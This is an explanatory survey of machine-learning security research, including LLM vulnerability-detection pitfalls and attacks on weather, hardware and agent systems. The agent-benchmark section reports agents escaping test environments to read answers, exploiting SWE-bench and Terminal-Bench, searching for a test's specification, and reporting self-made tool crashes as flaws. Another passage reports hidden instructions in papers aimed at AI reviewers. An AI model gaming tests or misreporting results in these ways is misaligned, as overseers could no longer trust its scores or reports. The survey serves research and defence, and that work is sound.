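The team describes model collapse and prompt sensitivity as new. Poisoning, wrong labels, leakage and spurious correlations are older problems that language models make worse, because nobody can check training data taken from a large part of the web, and companies rarely disclose what they trained on. Truncation, the surrogate fallacy and model ambiguity come from how companies build and offer these models, each of which has a maximum input length, comes in several sizes, and may change without getting a new name.

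### How much the count proves

The team searched eight leading security and software conferences from 2023 and 2024 and included every paper it found whose research required a language model, 72 in all. The figures therefore represent this literature better than the earlier study's 30 hand-picked papers represent the literature it covered. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls found. Research on repairing and detecting software vulnerabilities had the most pitfalls.

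The finding that every paper has a pitfall is less damning than it sounds, because a paper counted as having model ambiguity if it left out a single detail, such as the numerical precision of the model's weights. Most of the leakage verdicts are inferences. In 27 of the 47 papers, the reviewers had no direct evidence of leakage but considered it likely, for example because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. Two reviewers judged each paper independently, and their agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

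### Four experiments

To measure the effect of leakage, the team fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small model for code, on three collections of C and C++ functions, some with security flaws, and added growing shares of the test data to the training data. With 20 percent of the test data leaked, the F1 score rose by between 0.08 and 0.11, and it kept rising almost linearly as the share grew.

The same team found no sign that such leakage had happened with PrimeVul, one of the three collections. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first halves of 100 functions and 100 developers' notes from its source projects. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can learn from text it cannot recite, but it is a reason not to treat "public before the cutoff" as proof of leakage.

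To study truncation, the team counted tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that accepts at most 512 tokens.

| Collection | Flawed functions over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 | Over 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

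In the longer functions, the faulty line may be in the part the model never receives. The experiment shows how often this can happen, but not how much it lowers a detector's score.

A third experiment compared versions of OpenAI's models. Three models that a paper might loosely call "GPT-4" found 82, 62 and 41 percent of the hateful posts in the same test. Two of them could have been distinguished by their more specific names, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. A fairer comparison used two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in a game where each had to keep a key secret through 1,000 attempts to extract it. They revealed the key 4.6 and 16.1 percent of the time.

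Compressing a model by storing its weights with fewer bits also changed the results, but not always in the same direction. In one software package, Code Llama revealed the key in 18 percent of attempts when uncompressed and in 70 percent with two bits per weight. For Llama 2, the rate fell from 6.1 to 1.6 percent. A reader therefore can't make up for missing details by assuming that compressed models are easier to attack.

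In the last experiment, the team trained a small model on 50,000 pieces of Python code, had it write new code, trained the next model on that output, and repeated this ten times. The code became steadily less predictable to the first model, and more variable. This was an extreme test, because each later model was trained only on the previous model's output. The team didn't measure whether the later code worked or contained more security flaws.

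### Do detectors recognise flaws or formatting?

Researchers have examined vulnerability detection most closely, partly because VulDeePecker's reliance on punctuation had already raised doubts. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether newer detectors would still recognise a flaw when only the code's appearance changed. The team came from the software company SAP, TU Berlin and the Max Planck institute in Bochum.

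The detector LineVul correctly flagged a function from the programming language PHP but attributed the flaw to the wrong line, which fills a table with zeros. The symbols it focused on, such as double braces, appeared together in 198 flawed functions in the training data but only 67 harmless ones. When the researchers rewrote a few lines without removing the flaw, LineVul classified the function as clean.

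They then altered the whole test set. The figures are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 50 percent. ReVeal is an older kind of network that processes code as a graph.

| Test code | CodeT5+ | LineVul | LineVul trained on uniformly formatted code | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 93.1% | 83.6% | 63.6% |
| Reformatted in Google's style | 59.2% | 59.0% | 68.4% | 63.5% |
| Obfuscated | 53.6% | 52.1% | 57.3% | 50.5% |

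Both language models beat ReVeal by about 30 percentage points on the original code but did worse than ReVeal on reformatted code, even though reformatting changes little more than spaces and line breaks. Obfuscation is a less fair test, since it also scrambles names that help a human reviewer. Training on uniformly formatted code helped, but performance on the original code fell by about ten percentage points.

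Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six language models on code changed by 11 kinds of edit that leave a program's behaviour the same, such as renaming a function or adding a comment. On the Devign data, the edits lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points on average, though it started at just 65.7 percent. Training on code with the same edit recovered about 69 percent of the loss. Training with a different edit made the loss about 30 percent larger, so the models had learned to ignore only the edits they were trained on.

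Risse and Böhme also built a harder test from 13,100 functions labelled as flawed and the repaired version of each. Average accuracy fell to 43.4 percent, which is worse than guessing. The models flagged 65 percent of the repaired functions as flawed, compared with 13 percent of the harmless functions in the ordinary test. When the researchers trained the models on such pairs, accuracy reached 59.8 percent.

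### Half of the labels were wrong

Some of this failure may come from the data. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) took 100 functions labelled as vulnerable from each of three widely used collections. Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours checking the functions by hand.

| Collection | Functions that really contained the flaw | Best published F1 score | F1 score from word counts alone |
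|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 47 of 100 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 65 of 100 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The collections label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But a fix often also changes functions that had no flaw, for instance to pass along the size of a buffer. No detector can tell the "flawed" version of such a function from the "repaired" one. These pairs would push accuracy towards 50 percent, so they don't explain why the models in the patch test scored below that.

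The larger problem is missing context. In one example, a function divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. The program crashes if the number is zero, but the rest of the code may ensure that it never is. All 151 functions with real flaws depended on something outside the function in this way. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled as secure, and for 82 of them could imagine a plausible program in which the function would be vulnerable. Yet in 88 percent of the 81 detection papers they surveyed, a model had to judge a function in isolation.

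The word-count results show that a simple classifier can score highly on BigVul or Devign without using word order or analysing the code. Risse and colleagues call such shortcuts the only plausible explanation for the detectors' good performance. That claim is too strong for DiverseVul, where word counts did badly. A function can also contain useful evidence of a vulnerability without proving that it is vulnerable, as when it lacks a check that careful programmers usually include.

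*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that models with reported scores of up to 99 percent did much worse when tested on entire codebases.

### Counting variables

PrimeVul was meant to fix several of these problems. Its labels are cleaner, and all test functions are newer than the training functions. Of its 224,533 functions, drawn from 755 projects, only 2.7 percent are vulnerable. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues used it to compare language models with code metrics, a much older tool, in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025). All six authors were in Rieck's group in Berlin.

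A code metric is a number that describes a program's structure, such as how many loops it has or how deeply they are nested. The team calculated 23 metrics for every function and let a program spend up to ten minutes choosing and combining standard classifiers. None of the metrics depends on variable names or what the code is for.

| Method | Adjustable numbers in the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
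| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 125 million | 20.7% |
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.3% |
| CodeGen 2.5, fine-tuned | 7 billion | 18.6% |
| StarCoder 2, fine-tuned | 7 billion | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | Not published | 5.3% |
| Guessing | – | 4.4% |

Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90 percent of the score achieved with all 23 metrics. Longer, more complicated functions have more room for mistakes, so the number is a real clue, but it doesn't show a programmer what to fix. Adding the metrics to the language models improved their scores by less than 0.14 percentage points, which suggests that the models already had this information.

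To find out whether the models used it, Weissberg and colleagues took the previous and next versions of each function from its project's history. They recorded how much each edit changed the model's score (Δy) and how much change a linear formula based on the metrics predicted (Δs). The share of the variation that the metrics explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − average Δy)²

It was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, but close to 0 for the two models with about 7 billion parameters. The conclusion that language models work at the level of code metrics is therefore well supported only for the three small models. The team suspects that the larger models rely on other simple features, since deeper analysis should have produced better scores. But PrimeVul also presents functions in isolation, so the models may have had little context for deeper analysis.

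BIFOLD (2026) presented the study as evidence about the language models that companies now use to test software, but the experiments can't support that claim. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, which was given only 2,000 functions and had no training for the task.

### What changes when a model can run the program

In 2026, language models find real flaws in software in large numbers, so the detector scores above are weak evidence of what current models can do. The older detectors also judged only one function, whereas an agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) can read the rest of the program, run it, and look for an input that triggers the flaw. Risse and colleagues proposed asking for this kind of proof in 2024 because it makes the verdict checkable.

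Wrong labels and missing context are faults of the benchmarks, so a better model won't fix them. Sensitivity to formatting and confusion about patches are weaknesses of the particular models tested, all of which are small by current standards. Researchers would have to repeat the tests on larger models to know whether these weaknesses persist. The tie between language models and code metrics could come from the benchmarks or the models.

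Current systems still miss many flaws. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested six systems, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2, on 132 flaws in business logic. Code with such a flaw may run without crashing but break a rule its owners intended, for example by letting one customer open another's account. Together, the systems found 63 of the flaws and missed the other 69. Only two flaws were found by every system. The systems did better on flaws in access control and worse on flaws that required interpreting what the program was meant to do. Stronger models than these two exist, so the 69 missed flaws don't show a limit on AI in general.

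### Benchmarks that an agent can attack

Agents create a new difficulty, because an agent that is good at breaking into software may also break into the benchmark used to test it. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that a security benchmark itself needs defending. The article, which has four authors including Rieck, grew out of a workshop in April 2026. It supports its argument with examples and contains no new experiments.

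When an agent has to find a flaw in a well-tested cryptographic library and the correct answers are stored on the computer that runs the test, it may be easier to escape from the test environment and read them. In an audit that Abdelnabi and colleagues cite, agents exploited weaknesses in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, two popular tests, with a success rate of 100 percent. The auditors had encouraged the agents to cheat, so the audit doesn't measure how often agents cheat unprompted. But in another case, agents that were looking for information online began to recognise that they were in a test and searched for its specification.

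The article recommends keeping the answers behind strong technical barriers instead of trusting the agent not to cheat. Organisers can also plant canaries, which are random values in places an agent has no need to access unless it is cheating, and discard the agent's score if a canary appears in its output. The article also proposes that organisers pay for an attack in advance and treat the test as secure enough if an agent told to cheat fails after spending $10,000. They would have to repeat this with every stronger model.

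Benchmarks also go out of date. CyberGym has 1,507 known vulnerabilities and Cybench has 40 hacking challenges. Developers fix such flaws and publish explanations, which later models may learn from. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed, so results stay comparable over the years, and regularly replacing the rest with newly disclosed flaws.

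The third difficulty is that agents behave differently from run to run and write their own code. An agent might write a faulty testing tool and report the tool's crash as a flaw in the target. A benchmark that only checks for a crash would count this as a success. The article therefore calls for repeating runs, reporting the worst results alongside the average, and recording the agent's actions from outside its environment.

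Even when researchers run a test honestly, their figures can vary widely depending on what they count and how they format the questions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a benchmark called WASP, in which attacks succeeded up to 85.7 percent of the time at an intermediate step but only 16.7 percent from start to finish. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) cites a study by Gringras in which switching the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended answers shifted safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points.

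Most benchmarks measure either how well an agent attacks or how well it resists manipulation. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, none measures whether the same agent is both effective at security work and safe to use, which a company would need to know before giving the agent access to its systems.

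## Where else can an attacker interfere?

A learning system depends on numerical software, chips, data from many sources, and often other programs that act on its output. Image scaling was an early example of a weak point outside the model. Researchers in Berlin and Bochum have since found others, including weather satellites and the circuits that run a neural network.

### Weather observations

GenCast, a forecasting model from Google, represents the weather as a grid covering the whole planet. In the experiments below, the grid had 65,160 points and more than five million values, such as temperatures and wind speeds. GenCast uses the two latest states of the grid to predict the state 12 hours later, then uses its own predictions to forecast further ahead. It is a diffusion model and takes 40 noise-removal steps for each prediction.

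*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) adds small errors to both starting states so that the forecast for two days later shows extreme weather in a chosen city. The attack follows the gradient, as attacks on images do. Calculating the gradient through all 40 steps would take too much computing power, so the attack uses two steps, one with strong noise and one with weak noise, and draws new noise levels in each of 50 rounds.

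The errors also had to look natural. Weather services combine new observations with a short-term forecast, and the background error is the difference between that forecast and the combined result. The researchers required the added errors to average zero for each variable and limited their size to 0.25 percent of the background error. They considered this a cautious estimate of what an attacker who controls one satellite could do, since about 100 satellites supply data to the European forecasting centre.

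They tested 100 cities and counted a forecast as extreme if it deviated from normal by about as much as the top 1 percent of events.

| Forecast | Added noise needed | Average change at 0.25% noise | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.1% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 3.0% |
| Rain in 12 hours | Less than 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.2% |

The paper describes this as changing less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, which is misleading because the attack changed values across the whole grid and the percentages refer to the size of the changes.

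The attack could also hide real events. It moved Hurricane Katrina's landfall away from New Orleans in a forecast made two and a half days before the hurricane peaked in 2005. It also removed the 2006 European heat wave from a forecast, but the altered version showed summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would probably question.

The detection rates in the table come from a statistical test that assumes the defender knows the natural error exactly, so a real test would do worse. Running a conventional physics simulation whenever GenCast predicts extreme weather could expose a storm the attacker invented, but would miss one the attacker hid. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of such models unless forecasters can fully trust their data.

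An attacker needs the model's weights, which are public for most leading weather models, and control over some of the data. If the weights were secret, even 1,000 test queries would take about 500 days, because the system makes one forecast every 12 hours. The experiments changed the finished grid of weather data, so they don't show that false readings from one satellite would produce the same changes after a weather service had processed them. The attacker would also have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replaced the old one. The study used archived weather data and describes no real attack.

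### Choosing one's own reviewers

Many scientific conferences use software to match submitted papers with reviewers, partly by comparing each submission with the reviewers' own publications. In "No more Reviewer #2" (2023), listed by the Machine Learning and Security group, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues used adversarial learning to make small changes to a paper that influence which reviewers it is assigned.

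A simplified example shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose the software estimates what share of a text is about malware and what share is about hardware. For each topic, it multiplies the paper's share by the reviewer's share, then adds the results. Reviewer A's publications are 80 percent about malware, and reviewer B's are 30 percent.

| Submission | Score for reviewer A | Score for reviewer B |
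|---|---|---|
| 55% malware, 45% hardware | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 45% malware, 55% hardware | 0.47 | 0.52 |

If the author replaces some malware terms with hardware terms, the paper goes to reviewer B. The author controls the whole text and can usually look up the reviewers' publications, so they may be able to build a similar matching program and test changes on it without access to the conference's system.

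Reviewers can also cheat, because many conferences let them bid for papers they want to review, and a reviewer can bid for a friend's paper to help get it accepted. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (2021) proposes using bids to train a model of reviewers' preferences rather than to assign papers directly. This makes dishonest bids less effective but doesn't stop authors from choosing words strategically. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) examines how authors and reviewers could collude to exploit the text comparison.

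In a related attack, scientists have already put invisible instructions in papers submitted to real conferences to get positive reviews from language models, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). Most conferences forbid this and reject such papers if they notice. The same work found that authors can also raise an AI reviewer's score by having a language model rewrite their paper once, which breaks no current rule.

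### Different results from the same calculation

Neural networks rely on software libraries, such as Intel's MKL or Nvidia's cuBLAS, to multiply large matrices. These libraries add numbers in different orders, which can change the result because computers round after every step. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers near ten million are 1 apart. Adding 0.4 to 10,000,000 twice leaves it unchanged, because the computer rounds down both times. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds up to 10,000,001.

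Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, looked for pictures that the same network classifies differently depending on the library. Such a picture has to lie almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. To get it there, the attacker gives each of the n libraries a different target class yᵢ and averages the gradients:

δ = (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(fᵢ(x), yᵢ)

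Here fᵢ is the network as library i computes it, and ℓ is the error used to compute the gradient. The gradients for the different libraries push the picture x in different directions, which keeps it near the boundary. Before each calculation, the attacker rounds the picture to 8-bit brightness values so that the result can be saved as a picture.

The Berlin team tested six libraries in pairs. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

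| Pictures | Two processor libraries | A processor library and cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | 27–44% | 100% |

Graphics processors use separate code for convolutions, the layers that move small filters across a picture. These layers involve so many additions that the differences grow. The clothing network has no such layers, so cuBLAS had little effect there.

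The attack matters when a company tests a model on one kind of computer and runs it on another. It requires full knowledge of the model and the libraries, and the researchers ran the experiments on their own machines. An ordinary adversarial example gives an attacker with that knowledge more control, because it can push a picture well past the decision boundary.

Training on adversarial examples did not help enough, because it moves the boundary without removing the tiny regions where the libraries disagree. Möller and colleagues instead add a little noise that depends on the picture and a secret key. The same picture always gets the same noise, so results remain repeatable, but an attacker without the key can't predict which side of the boundary the picture will end up on. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate with cuBLAS from 95 percent to zero without reducing the network's accuracy.

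Rounding can also invalidate mathematical guarantees of robustness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that a guarantee for a network's exact calculations may not hold on the computer that runs it.

### Identifying the system behind a chatbot

Rounding differences can also reveal which system a language model runs on. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, one model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.38 on one system and 0.56 on another. If the model always chooses the more likely word, the user sees a different answer on each system.

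In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues used such differences to identify three components: the inference engine that manages requests, the software for attention (the step in which the model relates words to one another), and the graphics processor. They sent the model yes-or-no questions and asked it to find rare strings, retrieve numbers from long texts, and repeat sentences. A classifier then compared the answers with those from 30 known systems.

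Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. These are average accuracies for three small models:

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| Graphics processor | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

At temperature 0, as few as 113 questions were enough for identification. At higher temperatures, the researchers repeated each question 50 times, and the results were much worse if they had trained the classifier at a different temperature. The paper's claim that identification is reliable under random sampling therefore holds better for the engine than for the other two components.

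The attack itself requires only an ordinary chat window, but the attacker must know the model and its hidden instructions and have already collected answers from similar systems. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this infeasible for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which use their own software. Identifying the engine does no damage by itself, but it lets an attacker choose which known security flaws to try. Customers could use the same method to check whether a provider uses the hardware it advertises.

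Adding noise can hide the differences but makes some answers less consistent. Limiting the number of questions is easier, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

### A backdoor in the chip

In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a backdoor in an accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. A company that checks its model for backdoors usually assumes that the chip will run the model as stored.

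The manufacturer of an accelerator rarely knows which models customers will run on it, so the attack has four stages:

1. Someone adds a small programmable circuit to the accelerator's design before or during manufacturing. At this point the circuit does nothing.
2. After a customer has installed the chip, the attacker extracts the customer's model and computes a backdoor that changes as few of its weights as possible.
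3. The attacker loads the new weights into the hidden circuit, for example through a software update or in a car workshop.
4. When the chip receives the chosen model, the circuit replaces those weights during the calculation. It leaves all other models alone.

The researchers modified the design of a commercial accelerator from Xilinx and attacked a network that recognises traffic signs. The modification made the accelerator 0.24 percent larger and did not slow it down. When a trigger covered 6.25 percent of the picture, the network read stop signs as right-of-way signs. The backdoor changed only 30 weights, or 0.069 percent of the total, which implies that the network had only about 43,000 weights. The result therefore doesn't show how many changes a large model would need.

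The stored model never changes, so neither computing a checksum nor inspecting its weights reveals the backdoor. Comparing the chip with a clean one doesn't help if the designer or a supplier added the circuit, because then no clean version exists. The only option left is to work out what the chip's circuits do, which is very difficult.

The attacker needs access to both the supply chain and the finished device, but not to the training data. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could manage this. Their evidence comes from a chip design they had modified themselves.

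A chip can also activate a backdoor without a hidden circuit. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes models that give different predictions on different hardware.

### Agents that rely on predictions

An AI agent that manages a computer may run commands it can't undo. Some researchers propose that the agent first consult a world model, which predicts the result of an action. If the prediction looks harmless, the agent runs the command.

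The prediction can miss serious damage. In one example, a script deletes old files from a folder whose name is stored in a variable. The world model predicts what would happen if the variable existed, as it would on GitHub's servers. The variable doesn't exist on the real computer, so the command deletes system programs.

In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two world models with 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven difficulties. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real output exactly.

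| Difficulty | Qwen-AgentWorld | Meta's Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in comments | 96% | 55% |
| Misleading names or structure | 91% | 31% |
| Long calculations | 48% | 31% |
| Differences between software versions | 41% | 9% |
| Random results or timing | 31% | 9% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
| Dependence on the network, clock or devices | 5% | 11% |

Better training could help with the first two difficulties and with long output. The others are more fundamental, because no program can predict the running time of every other program, and no model can determine the state of a network it can't observe. In one test, Qwen-AgentWorld gave the correct result of a calculation that hadn't finished on a real computer after an hour. An agent that relied on this prediction could tie up the machine.

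The paper's headline figure, that attackers can cause wrong predictions up to 95 percent of the time, comes from the last row. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a wrong time of day. The researchers did not carry out a complete attack on an agent. An attacker would have to get a script to the agent, for instance through prompt injection, but would not need the model's weights. A free language model wrote all the test scripts. Imgrund and colleagues know of no publicly available agent that relies on a world model, so the study is a warning about a proposed design.

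Their main advice is to treat both the agent and the world model as untrusted. The agent's software can look up the date or choose random numbers in advance, provided the real run uses the same values. It can also compare several predictions and limit the time, memory and output of every command.

### Steering a vehicle with pictures

A vehicle that navigates by camera keeps making predictions, so an attacker who wants to control it has to mislead it repeatedly. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed attaching a printed pattern to one drone to influence another. They optimised the pattern together with its position in the victim's camera image. A follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), used several patterns, each suitable for several positions, and a policy for choosing among them.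 This lets the attacker try to cause a particular movement rather than just any error. Both the patterns and the policy require full knowledge of the victim's network.

Hanfeld later worked with Imgrund, Rieck and others on "Controlling Autonomous Vehicles using Continuous Adversarial Patches", which BIFOLD's page *Erik Imgrund* dates to November 2026. *Beyond Crash* (2026), by another group, shows how such control can work on a road. The attacker drives in front of the victim and displays a pattern on the back of the car. A rear-facing camera records the victim's reaction, which software uses to choose the next pattern. The attack worked in a simulator and on a small model car.

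Fooling a network doesn't always change how the vehicle drives, because other software processes the network's output. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) therefore tests patterns against complete driving systems in a simulator, aiming to make the car stop or steer wrongly. This is a better test than counting wrong predictions, but it leaves out the difficulties of a real road.

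Drones that follow a person by camera alone may be easier targets than drones that also measure distance with another sensor, because the attacker has only one signal to falsify. In a demonstration, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used a patterned umbrella to make camera-only drones misjudge their distance from the person holding it, according to heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella*.

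## Do published attacks match real threats?

An attack can work in an experiment and still be useless to a criminal who has an easier way to get the same result. Critics have used this point against much of the research on robustness, a model's ability to withstand attacks. They make four claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- Real attackers seldom need changes that people can't see.
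- They take the cheapest route, which often bypasses the model.
- They know less about the model, and can query it less often, than experiments assume.
- They have to get past a whole system, and the model is only one part of it.

### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the rules that well over fifty papers on defences assume attackers follow. The team, from Google and Princeton, included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this line of research with the fast gradient sign method. In nearly all the defence papers, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. The team looked for a real product whose attackers would have to follow such rules.

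| What the attacker is free to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None that the team found convincing |
| Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter, since viewers will put up with odd cropping |
| Make any input that doesn't look suspicious | Wearing a disguise to get past face recognition while guards are watching |
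| Make any input that carries a certain content | Sending spam or malware |
| Make any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Subtle changes can still help an attacker, for instance by delaying detection, but an attacker who can't make a change invisible will make a visible one. The usual measures of change also don't match what people see well. Shifting a photograph by one pixel makes no visible difference, yet it counts as a large change because the measures compare the images pixel by pixel.

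A defence can do well under these rules and still make the model easier to fool. An attacker can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary images from 5 to 10 percent, the attacker needs about 10 tries instead of 20. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised that error rate.

They also tested what was then the best defence for images of handwritten digits, which protected against limited changes to any pixel. When they changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the network misclassified every image. Drawing a line across the digit also worked, and it required no knowledge of the network and a median of six queries.

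Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much errors on ordinary images matter. In his view, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and gradient attacks find them reliably. Developers should therefore weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a more robust model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

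### The cheapest way in

Papers on small changes to inputs often mention a stop sign altered to mislead a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Carmakers have to solve this problem anyway, because signs also fall over in the wind.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what real attackers do. The team included people from Meta and Norton, as well as Fabio Pierazzi, who had helped design the code-transplant attack on Drebin. The idea grew out of a July 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists, where, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". Rieck co-wrote the seminar's report.

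In August 2022 the team searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In 2020 the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 30 percent of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The search found no evidence of attacks on that scale, though the database includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

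The team then obtained data from a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to find web pages that imitate well-known companies. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages, which it passed to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. Of the 100, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the name. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades against software that reads text in images.

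This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. Nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how its maker designed it, and Apruzzese and colleagues admitted in their 2023 talk that they could not yet prove the claim in their title. The sample also came only from pages the detector was unsure about, so it would not have included an attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

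Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says attackers prefer simple methods because of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him as saying that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious pattern for defenders to recognise, not computing an adversarial example.

Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed this for every page. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries, but their last submission came on day 42 and relied on extensive expert knowledge. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of their time waiting to see how their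 rivals did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in effort. The fourth team sent 9,982 queries, which were automated and probably took little human work.

### What attackers know

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the threat models common in research with what 271 practitioners reported about their own systems, including who can access the data and the model. Each threat model applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would in practice.

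Published attacks differ most from real threats where outsiders never see the model's answers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that this applies to systems that detect network intrusions. Real attackers cannot query the model or access its gradients, and many of the features depend on each other, which rules out most computed changes. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. Carlini (2021), who has broken many published defences, said much the same about malware detectors in a talk urging colleagues to work on real systems.

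Attackers succeed much less often when their knowledge is incomplete. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites experiments in realistic settings where attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those with full knowledge.

Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks.

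| Property | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Considers only deep learning | 89% |
| Runs its experiments on images | 63% |
| Considers malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Experiments on a real machine-learning system | 20% |
| Does not mention economics | 27% |

Only three papers gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues criticize how many researchers chose to study neural networks for images, but they don't fault the individual papers, since the choice is legitimate. They also found encouraging signs, including more papers in which the attacker has limited knowledge or few queries.

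### One part of a larger system

Facebook's protection against spam has four layers, as the same paper describes:

1. Automation: Does the action come from a script or bot?
2. Access: Did the user obtain the account or permission legitimately?
3. Activity: Does the account behave like an ordinary user's?
4. Application: Does the post contain forbidden content, such as nudity?

Attacks in research papers usually target a content classifier and assume that the attacker sees its decision. A spammer whom Facebook blocks doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the site may treat the same post differently another time. An attack that needs thousands of queries would also have to get past the automation check. The case study describes this layered defense but doesn't report how many spammers get through.

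Researchers in Bochum have made a similar criticism. Eisenhofer's thesis, *Security of machine learning systems*, argues that the usual threat models don't adequately describe what real attackers know, want and can do. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that learned models, like very large programs, are uncertain and hard to interpret, and that defenders can adapt the practices that already protect such programs.

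Raff and colleagues go further and advise most companies not to build robust models at all. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input. The two models make equally many errors when

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z, which gives z = A · p

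If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Robust training usually reduces accuracy by more than that, and it can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

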